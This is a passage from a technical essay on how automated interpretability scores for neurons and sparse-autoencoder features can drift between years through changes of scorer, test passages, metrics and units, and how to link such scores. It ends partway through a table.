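Chen concluded that the cue affects the scores but that harm to the ranking is "not shown". The test has low power, with one scorer and 49 features from a single SAE. Chen also tried the rule on artificial scores that mixed the cue with the natural-window scores, and it detected harm only once the cue's weight reached about 0.6. The test could therefore have missed a smaller distortion of the ranking.

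Chen also checked whether the cue affects which description of a feature scores best. The 49 features had 105 stored descriptions in total, and for 36 features the same description scored best on both sets of passages. But the best description differed between two halves of a single set nearly as often as it did between the two sets, so the sample is too small to tell whether the cue has an effect.

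A rank correlation of 0.73 is much higher than the near-chance agreement that van der Ben and colleagues found between corpora. Jev scored the same descriptions on both sets of passages, whereas the explainer in the other study wrote new ones for every corpus. Jev also predicted activity for every token, so each score was based on hundreds of predictions. Feature rankings may be reasonably stable when the test is large enough and the descriptions stay fixed.

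### Cues that move between software versions

The cues vary with the source of the test items. Chen checked fuzzing items from several sources, and the table gives the balanced accuracy of rules that never use the description.

| Source of the items | Rule using one position | Rule counting marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, early 2025 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
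| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, August 2025 to March 2026 | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |
| delphi, centred passages | 0.994 | 0.935 | – |

The newer Neuronpedia runs use 127-token passages in which the token with the strongest activation can appear anywhere, so the middle token gives little information. But the passages that don't activate the feature have about twice as many marks as those that do. There are only 27 of these runs, on 12 features.

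In delphi, EleutherAI's library, every silent passage has a mark at the same position, three quarters of the way through, so a scorer can identify silent passages from the mark's position alone. Centring delphi's passages removes this cue by putting the strongest token at that position too. The 0.994 comes from a different position, which Chen picked after seeing the data. The centring option is also reversed in recent versions of delphi, so a user who asks for centred passages gets uncentred ones, and two groups could report the same setting but have run opposite tests. SAEBench also centres its windows but shows them without marks, so none of these rules applies to it.

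Chen noticed another problem in delphi while copying its sampling procedure. The library resets its random-number generator before choosing passages for the explainer and again before choosing the test passages, so the explainer has already read 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature. A later version that fixed this would probably give lower scores for the same features.

The cues in the marks can affect published fuzzing scores only if the scorers use them. The scorers seem to ignore the middle token, but it is less clear whether they use the number of marks. On the 50 features where Chen tested this, the three language-model scorers did better on features where counting marks also worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may be responding to the number of marks, or those features may be easier to recognise.

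Even slight use of a cue would be enough to shift a yearly average. Imagine a scorer that is right 80% of the time on its own reading but follows the middle-token cue on one item in ten. On items like Neuronpedia's from early 2025 its balanced accuracy would be

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.979 = 0.818

and on items like the newer ones it would be 0.775. The drop of 0.043 would come entirely from a change in how the software cuts its passages. Paulo and colleagues' median fuzzing score rose by 0.06 when Llama 70B replaced Llama 8B as the explainer, so an unannounced software update could hide most of the gain from a much better explainer. As with a change of judge, a check on rankings could miss it.

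## What a high score does not show

Suppose a research group solved every measurement problem described so far and used the same explainer, scorer and clean test passages every year. Its scores would then change only when the explained units changed. A rise still wouldn't necessarily mean that people understood language models better, because the score also depends on which units the group picks and how simple their behaviour is.

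### From neurons to features

The biggest change of units so far has been from neurons to SAE features. Besides the Gemma comparison already described, Paulo and colleagues tested a smaller Gemma SAE and ran the same comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives median fuzzing scores.

| Units | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.55 |
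| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | – |
| SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | – |
| SAE with 262,000 features | – | 0.81 |

The score gap between the better neuron variant and the largest SAE is nearly twice as large on Llama (0.26) as on Gemma (0.14). Llama's neurons score no higher than an SAE with random weights, which scores 0.55.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations does not change the model. The SAE provides directions along which the activations follow patterns people can name, which helps them find out what information a layer holds. But SAE training rewards reconstructing the activations from a few active units, and the model may not compute with those units.

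Neurons can also score well if the model is trained to keep most of them inactive, as in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which allows only a few neurons to be active at once. GPT-4o mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to classify 20 new passages, half of which did not activate the neuron. Average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same validation loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. The subject model did become easier to describe, but the result is not evidence about ordinary dense models. This score and SAEBench's are both called AutoInterp, but chance is 0.5 here, while a judge that always answers "None" gets 0.71 on SAEBench's version.

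### Trained SAEs on random models

If a high score showed that an SAE had found something the model learned, a model that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

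| Version | What it keeps from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The vectors that represent each token at the input and output |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Step 0 | Nothing, since these are the weights from before training |
| Control | All the weights, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random input vector |

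Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, and reported fuzzing scores as AUROC. The trained and randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B had overlapping scores, while the control was near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap was smaller for larger models. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much SAE training data and with other SAE sizes, and found the same pattern.

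For example, one feature from the untrained 6.9B model activates on the word "papers", whether the passage is about academic papers, abrasive papers or a vehicle's papers. The explainer described it as the word "papers", often in contexts about written documents. A scorer given this description can do well in fuzzing by checking whether the marked word is "papers". The description is mostly right, but it can't be about anything the model learned.

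This null differs from the untrained SAE that scored 0.55. Paulo and colleagues kept the trained Gemma model and replaced the SAE with 131,072 random directions, which rarely follow a pattern that anyone could describe. Heap and colleagues trained the SAE on a randomised model. The 0.55 is a suitable baseline for the claim that an SAE has found describable patterns. The claim that the patterns come from the model's training needs the randomised-model baseline, which can be almost as high as the trained model's own score. Chen's rules that ignore the description can't provide this baseline either, because here the scorer reads a correct description.

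Randomising part of an SAE lowers its score only slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting weights. In a looser variant, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

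The looser variant is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can get 36% of its squared length from training. The interpretability scores also come from single runs. Even so, a difference of 0.03 is smaller than many of the shifts that changing the scorer or test passages can cause.

Metrics for image models can fail similar checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One metric, CKNNA, scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. Only the paper's own matching scores and a metric called TAPAScore separated the trained SAEs from both baselines.

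### Why random models have describable features

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both involving superposition. A layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and having only a few concepts active at once.

One hypothesis is that the input text already has this structure and random weights preserve it. Let z be a long list of concepts, almost all of them zero for a given token, and let D contain the direction of each concept. The input is then

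x = Dz + noise

and multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + new noise

Multiplying by W changes the concepts' directions from D to WD but leaves the concepts in z unchanged, so an SAE can still look for them. The word "papers" is rare and always starts from the same vector, so it produces a consistent pattern even in a random network. In the control, it starts from a new vector each time and produces no such pattern. Real networks also include nonlinear steps, but in a toy example with three concepts in two dimensions, the structure survived a small random network with such a step.

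The other hypothesis is that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. Heap and colleagues fed a small random network either artificial data in superposition or Gaussian noise, and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. The SAEs could reconstruct the superposed inputs with far fewer active units than the noise inputs. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, so the network seems to produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both hypotheses and left open which one matters more for their main result.

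Earlier work on chess models found that SAEs extract considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare.

### Measuring what the score misses

Heap and colleagues expected the trained model to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Let q(t) be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in the passages the explainer sees. The token entropy is

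H = − Σ q(t) log₂ q(t)

A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that activates equally on four different words has an entropy of 2.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The trained version had some features with both high entropy and a high score, which means one description captured a pattern spread over many words. Those features are the best evidence of learned structure, but an average score mixes them with single-word features.

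Entropy can't replace the score, because the control had consistently high entropy even though it had nothing to describe. Entropy also isn't a direct measure of abstractness, and Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They claim only that the average score doesn't show SAEs finding anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra there. Their experiments cover one family of models, one text collection and one explainer.

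The researchers' most important result for a yearly series may be that AUROC rose with the size of the subject model for every version except the control. They suspect that the dictionaries are responsible, because each SAE has 64 features per dimension of the layer, so larger models get larger dictionaries, which make the test easier.

If a research group moves to a larger subject model each year, its null baseline (the score of a randomised copy of the model) could rise. Suppose the trained model scores 0.70 one year and 0.80 the next, while the randomised copy scores 0.60 and then 0.75. The published score rises by 0.10, but the trained model's lead over the copy falls from 0.10 to 0.05. With neurons the bias could go the other way, since scores in the GPT-2 family fell as the models grew.

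### Metrics that accept wrong descriptions

The "papers" feature has an accurate description of something trivial. A wrong description can also score highly if the metric doesn't penalise that kind of error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for this weakness.

They give the example of a unit that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" is too broad, but it has a recall of 1 because it covers every picture that activates the unit. "Dog" is too narrow, but it has a precision of 1 because both dog pictures activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

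Their two sanity checks generalise this example. The missing labels test starts from a correct description and randomly removes half of the inputs it covers. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the description covers twice as many. In both cases the score should fall. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the test. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell by more than 0.001, for the metrics closest to those used in automated interpretability.

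| Metric | Where researchers use it | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Specificity ratings | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Accuracy | SAEBench's score | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| AUROC | Detection and fuzzing | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random text | Most simulation scores | 88% | 60% | Fails |
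| Correlation, uniformly sampled text | Simulation on random text | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-2 XL | 94% | 100% | Passes |

IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) also pass. Precision, Spearman correlation and the difference in average activation with and without the concept fail, and two other metrics gave inconclusive results.

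Most of the failures come from units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on a share p of inputs, and a description covers all of those and equally many silent ones. Recall is 1 and precision is ½, and

balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a description matches every input that activates a unit, plus an equal number that don't. If the unit is active on 10% of inputs, balanced accuracy falls to 0.94, a noticeable drop. If it is active on 0.1%, balanced accuracy is 0.9995, and the over-broad description looks perfect. The correlation for such a rare unit would be about √½, or 0.71. Most SAE features are at least this rare, so this error barely lowers their balanced accuracy when detection and fuzzing use random negatives.

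The table doesn't apply exactly to every pipeline. Accuracy fails the missing labels test when the neuron or feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, because a description that matches no inputs is then almost always right. SAEBench avoids this by including four active windows among its 14, but over-broad descriptions can still pass because its negatives are random.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose function they knew, such as neurons in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Full correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of a perfect 1, while balanced accuracy scored 0.80, AUROC 0.77 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Top-and-random sampling saves a lot of compute, but it made correlation one of the worst metrics in this test.

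The tests use labels that are known to be correct, so they don't measure errors by a language-model scorer. The results were essentially the same when real broader categories replaced the random extra labels, which may seem unlike the mistakes that explainers make. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. The random Pythia models show why, since a perfect description of the "papers" feature would also get a full score on F1 or correlation.

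### Does a higher score predict usefulness?

People could accept an imperfect measure of understanding if it predicted whether features were useful. One possible use is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the subject model's activations to make the model write about a chosen concept. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs across three subject models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared each SAE's SAEBench score with its steering score.

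A language-model judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any one of them makes the score 0. Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings using Kendall's τ. They counted each pair of SAEs as +1 if the more interpretable one also steered better and −1 if it steered worse, then averaged over all pairs.

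Kendall's τ between SAEs' interpretability scores and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The correlation was stronger for Qwen 2.5 3B (0.46) than for Gemma 2 2B (0.22). It also depended on sparsity, and was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token but −0.22 among those with about 520. Each of these sparsity groups had only 15 SAEs, so their values are uncertain.

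Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, with similar improvements on the other two models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score was −0.07, with an interval that includes zero. They concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best.

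The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The gain is relative to each SAE's starting score, so an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. Since interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, this could lower the correlation by itself. The interpretability score is also an average over the whole SAE, not just the selected features.

The weak correlation of 0.298 is better supported, though noise in both scores probably makes it look weaker than it is. Huang and colleagues' causal test of GPT-2 XL neurons was broadly consistent with it. A research group that chose SAEs for steering by their interpretability scores would do better than chance but would often choose wrongly.

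### What an average leaves out

A published score is usually the average or median over a sample of features that were active in some text. Even if every description in the sample were accurate and informative, the score would leave out much of the layer.

A high score does not cover features that were never active, such as the 15% of features in Gemma's 131,000-feature SAE that stayed inactive on Paulo and colleagues' text. Some of these features were not dead. Only 5% stayed inactive when the model read passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the SAE's training, instead of 256, and only 1% did on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. In the original text, 30% of this SAE's features activated fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% for the 16,000-feature SAE, although the larger SAE has a higher median fuzzing score.

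The average also omits whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. A layer's activations are the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its direction, and an error:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error

Researchers usually report reconstruction error as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, fully trained SAEs reached 0.85, so their features left 15% of the variance unexplained. Interpretability scores do not always reflect this error. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two features per dimension and four active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly less well than the standard ones but had similar interpretability scores.

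SAE features score higher than neurons, but they capture only part of a layer's activation, so their high scores don't show that the layer has been explained. A layer's neurons together make up all of its activation, so the low score across all of GPT-2 XL's neurons applied to everything the researchers had set out to explain.

Reporting explained variance next to the score doesn't fully solve this either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance, but one of those three recovered only three of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered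 43%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong features.

An average score also counts every feature equally, so it can rise when a larger SAE splits the same concepts into more features. Suppose an SAE has 50 features that score 0.9 and 50 that score 0.6, for an average of 0.75. A larger SAE splits each of the features that score 0.9 into five narrower ones that also score 0.9. The average rises to 0.85, although the larger SAE describes the same concepts and the other 50 features still score 0.6.

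Scoring features one at a time also does not show how they work together. A layer might have one feature for praise and another for negation, both with perfect descriptions. To understand how the model handles "not very good", we would still need to know how later layers combine the two, which neither score measures.

### Scores as filters

Researchers who use these scores can reply that they never meant them to measure understanding. Oikarinen and colleagues say the purpose of a description is only to approximate, in readable form, which inputs activate a unit. Paulo and colleagues want scores mainly to check whether a description is faithful to its feature, to discard bad descriptions cheaply and to give feedback for improving the explainer. A website with millions of feature descriptions needs some way to warn users about the worst ones, because nobody could check them all by hand.

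Scores are useful for checking individual descriptions, because people shouldn't rely on a description that can't help a capable scorer tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. Whether the feature reflects something the model learned is a separate question, and a user who looks up a feature may only need to know what activates it. Even for this purpose, a filter that tests descriptions against random non-activating passages lets over-broad ones through, and scores from a single sample of passages can rank features almost at random.

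Paulo and colleagues also suggest that aggregate scores can reveal when an SAE as a whole is poor. Heap and colleagues' results only partly support this. When they trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with one million tokens instead of a billion, the scores fell sharply in the later layers, correctly indicating a problem. But the scores of the tiny SAEs did not reveal their bad reconstruction. A low average is therefore a good reason to distrust an SAE, but a high average can also occur with a badly trained SAE or a model that has learned nothing.

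## Ways to link scores from different years

Researchers have to link an explanation score from 2023 with one from 2026 before comparing them, which means running both versions of the test on the same items to put the scores on the same scale. Published results rarely allow this because new papers tend to use different models, units and test passages.

### Published scores from 2023 to 2026

The last column of the table lists the arguments of the score function that changed from the row above. M is the subject model, U the units, E the explainer, G the scorer, T the text, R the sampling rule and m the metric.

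| Source | Subject model and units | Explainer | Scorer | Metric | Test passages | Score | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Simulation, mean | Strongest and random excerpts | 0.15 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 480 neurons | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Simulation, mean | Modelled on the original | 0.12 | U, G |
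| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 neurons | Best of 25 descriptions | Trained simulator | Simulation, mean | 20 strong excerpts, 5 random | 0.61 | All but m |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 9B, 100 SAE features | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Simulation, median | Whole activation range, plus silent passages | 0.29 | All |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 9B, over 500 SAE features | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing, median | Whole activation range, plus silent passages | 0.76 | U, m |
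| van der Ben and colleagues, 2026 | Pythia-160M, about 250 SAE features | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash | Simulation, mean | Four text collections | 0.57–0.71 | All |
| Chen, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 400 neurons | GPT-4, descriptions from 2023 | Jev | Simulation, mean | The 2023 excerpts | 0.197 | All but m |

No row differs from the one above it in only one argument. Lee and colleagues come close to changing only one, since their 480 neurons are a random sample of the original ones. The standard error of their average is about 0.005, so the choice of neurons can't explain a drop of 0.03. Most of the drop probably comes from using GPT-3.5 as the scorer, though the prompts and the version of GPT-4 may have differed too.

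The top and bottom rows are the only pair from different years that isolates one argument. Even here, subtracting the two scores in the table gives a rise of about 0.05, while Jev's average exceeded GPT-4's by 0.037 on the same 400 neurons. The rest of the rise comes from which neurons are in the sample.

The metric's name will keep encouraging comparisons across years. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes polysemantic neurons, still defines its score as the correlation between simulated and true activations on held-out text. Even summaries of a single dataset can disagree. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that 0.33% of GPT-2 XL neurons score at least 0.8, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited the top 0.6%. The lower figure seems to come from OpenAI's rounded "over 1,000 neurons", which is a minimum. Plotting both shares by publication date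 would show a change even though the underlying data are the same.

### Differences that could survive new models

Comparisons within one paper are safer, and they show how large an effect must be for it to likely remain after a change of models. Paulo and colleagues report median fuzzing scores for Gemma 2 9B with several changes made one at a time.

| What changed | Before | After | Difference |
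|---|---|---|---|
| Units, from the 32 most active neurons to 131,000 SAE features | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Explainer, from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Passages shown to the explainer, from the strongest to the whole range | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| SAE size, from 16,000 to 131,000 features | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Number of passages shown, from 10 to 40 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Scorer, from Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

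Sampling error is a lesser concern. With about 500 features per median, and half of the features scoring between 0.67 and 0.86, the standard error of a difference between two medians is about 0.011, so even the differences of 0.03 are probably real for this pipeline.

A new explainer or scorer can still shrink or reverse a difference between two kinds of unit if it helps one kind more than the other. Suppose a new explainer raises scores by 0.06, the same gain as moving from Llama 8B to 70B. If only neurons gained, the gap between neurons and features would shrink from 0.14 to 0.08. If only the smaller SAE gained, the larger SAE would go from leading by 0.03 to trailing by 0.03.

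The advantage of features over neurons is therefore the difference most likely to remain. It was also larger on Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.26. The effect of SAE size is much less certain, because random negatives also become easier as the SAE grows.

The 0.06 for the explainer needs more caution because Paulo and colleagues print identical Llama 8B medians for the change of explainer and the change of scorer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B differed by 0.05 on fuzzing in Neuronpedia's stored runs, so strong scorers are not all interchangeable, despite the zero for the scorer. A gap of that size between two papers with different scorers is weak evidence that the units differ.

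### Freezing the scorer

A research group could avoid scorer inflation by always using the same scorer. This would require an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The group would need to save the weights, prompt, solved examples, answer scale, inference software and any compression settings. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B is an obvious candidate because many existing median scores were computed with it.

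A fixed scorer doesn't improve as descriptions do. If an explainer in 2028 correctly identifies a subtle programming error that activates a feature, a scorer from 2024 may be unable to find that error in new code. The description would then score badly, and the scores would understate progress. Scores could also overstate progress if researchers spend years tuning explainers against one scorer and the explainers learn to write what that scorer responds to.

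A group can watch for both problems by also scoring a few hundred of each year's descriptions with a current scorer. If the gap between the two scorers widens over the years, the frozen one is probably missing something in the newer descriptions. The current scorer may also be adding its own knowledge, so people should read some of the descriptions where the two disagree most.

### Re-scoring old descriptions and re-explaining old units

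The alternative is to re-score the old descriptions on the old test passages with an updated scorer, as Chen did with OpenAI's release. This is possible only if the earlier group published its descriptions, passages and activations. Paulo and colleagues released their descriptions and code, but someone who rebuilds the test from these may draw different passages, which alone can change the scores.

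Re-scoring needs a fairly large sample. In Chen's comparison of Jev with GPT-4, the standard error of 0.006 on 400 neurons implies that the difference between the scorers varied by about 0.12 from neuron to neuron. An average over n neurons then has a standard error of

0.12 / √n

With 40 neurons, as in Chen's pilot, the standard error is 0.019, about half of the shift that Chen later found. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about 580 neurons.

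Re-explaining the old units with the new explainer requires the subject model and the SAE, so outsiders can't do it for features of a private model such as Claude 3 Sonnet. Re-explaining them gives the score that the same units would get today. The new descriptions don't make the old ones wrong, so the group should keep both scores and label them clearly.

### Splitting a rise into its parts

In an invented example, a group publishes an average simulation score of 0.30 for an SAE in 2024. In 2026 it publishes 0.52 for a new SAE, using a new explainer and a new scorer. To find out where the 0.22 rise came from, the group scores the old SAE with every combination of old and new explainer and scorer, using the same features and test passages each time.

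| Old SAE | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old explainer | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| New explainer | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The old SAE scores 0.45 with both new models, so the new SAE accounts for 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.07 of the rise. The other 0.15 comes from the new models, and it is score inflation if the claim is that SAEs have become easier to describe.

The 0.15 doesn't split cleanly between the explainer and the scorer. The new explainer adds 0.04 with the old scorer and 0.08 with the new one. The new scorer adds 0.07 to the old descriptions and 0.11 to the new ones. The extra 0.04 is an interaction, a gain that appears only when both models change:

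0.45 − 0.34 − 0.37 + 0.30 = 0.04

Averaging the two estimates for each model gives 0.06 for the explainer and 0.09 for the scorer, which add up to 0.15. But the interaction is worth reporting separately, because it has two very different possible causes. The new descriptions may contain details that only the new scorer can use, which would be a real improvement. Or the same model may be both explainer and scorer, and be unusually good at interpreting its own phrasing.

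The 0.07 for the new SAE has a similar limit, because it comes from the new pipeline alone. Running the new SAE through the old pipeline would show whether its advantage depends on the new models.

These runs cost little. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, scoring 400 features costs about 14 dollars per combination using all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B, and about 880 dollars using token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most expensive option they list.

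### Linking through shared items

Schools and examination boards have a similar problem when they compare results from two different test papers. They can include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both papers and use them to work out how much harder one paper is. For explanation scores, the anchor items are old descriptions with their test passages, and the two scorers are like two versions of the test.

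The simplest link adds the average shift to every old score. A linear link also allows for a difference in spread:

linked score = μ_new + (σ_new / σ_old) × (old score − μ_old)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the anchor items' scores under each scorer. Suppose the anchors have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 under the old scorer, and 0.36 and 0.12 under the new one. An old score of 0.50 becomes 0.36 + 1.2 × 0.20 = 0.60. Adding only the difference in means would give 0.56.

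A link's accuracy depends on how closely the anchors match the units of interest. In Chen's comparison of Llama 8B with Jev, stored snippets and longer windows needed very different corrections, so anchors from one kind of passage would have given the wrong correction for the other. Error also accumulates when each year is linked only to the year before. If every link has a standard error of 0.006, five independent links have a combined standard error of about 0.013. Linking each new scorer directly to the original anchors avoids this accumulation.

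METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has re-measured models in this way for a different score, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new evaluation software. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

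| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |

METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than half, but it would have fallen if METR had re-run only the two GPT-4 versions and applied their shift to every other model. Anchors for explanation scores should therefore cover the whole range, from neurons that almost no description fits to features that are easy to describe.

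The re-measurement also shortened the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR could not easily re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old estimates in a "stitched" trend over the whole period. The doubling time in that trend was 196 days, the same as before. Stitching assumes that the new test would have given those three models the same estimates as the old one, but both GPT-4 estimates fell, which is a reason to doubt that.

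METR also used the two-by-two design, testing three models on each combination of old or new tasks and old or new software. The table gives the estimates for o3 in minutes.

| o3 | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the tasks first gives +22 for the tasks and +3 for the software. In the opposite order, the software change gives −16 and the task change +41. These differences may be noise, because the uncertainty in each estimate is much larger, but a group that ran only one of the two middle combinations would not have known that the split depended on the order.

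Scores in a series can also change without anyone rerunning a model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows the old and new series and links to the raw data and analysis code, so others can redo such corrections. OpenAI's release for GPT-2 XL similarly let Chen compute a rank correlation for GPT-4 in 2026 without access to the original simulator.

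### Withdrawn models and public answers

Companies withdraw commercial models, and losing the old scorer is a bigger problem than losing the old explainer. If the old explainer is withdrawn, its published descriptions remain, so a group can still fill in all four combinations for the old SAE. If the old scorer is withdrawn, nobody can use it to score the new descriptions. In the invented example, the 0.34 would be missing. The group could still report that the new scorer added 0.07 to the score of the old descriptions and that the new explainer then added 0.08, but it would not know that the new explainer's gain was only 0.04 under the old scorer.

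The best protection is to run the overlap before a model is withdrawn. METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 while it still could, using the old software. A group can also have an open-weight scorer grade every set of descriptions from the start. If the commercial scorer is later withdrawn, the open one still links scores from different years, though it has the limits of a frozen scorer.

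Published data create the opposite problem, because a later model may have been trained on them. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-2 XL files, public since May 2023, and the descriptions that Paulo and colleagues released for several sets of Gemma and Llama SAEs. A scorer that had memorized the true activations would get a high simulation score without using the description. An explainer that had memorized an old description might repeat it instead of writing a better one, so re-explaining would partly test the new model's memory rather than its ability to explain.

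Shuffled descriptions won't always reveal that a scorer has memorized the released data, so new text is a better check. GPT-2 XL is public, so researchers can run it on text written after the scorer's training ended and record the activations. They can then compare the new scorer's lead over an open model from before May 2023 on the released excerpts and on the new ones. A smaller lead on the new excerpts suggests memorization, although the new text may also be harder.

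For SAEs, a group can train a new dictionary on the same model and keep its activations private. No explainer could have memorised those features, but outsiders have to trust the group's scores. Publishing each private set after a year or two of use would be a reasonable compromise.

### Dropping the explainer

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes one source of inflation with a test called intruder detection, which uses no written descriptions. The scorer sees five passages of 32 tokens, four that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. They have marks on their active tokens, and the intruder has marks on random tokens. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

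For a feature that activates on currency signs, the scorer might see four passages about prices with "£", "€" or "$" marked, and one about football with "about" and "men" marked. The scorer doesn't have to put the pattern into words, so features that people can recognise but would struggle to describe in a sentence can also score well.

Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features from SAEs of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They did the task themselves and averaged 65%, or 78% for the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. With 56 features, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.90.

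| Scorer | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
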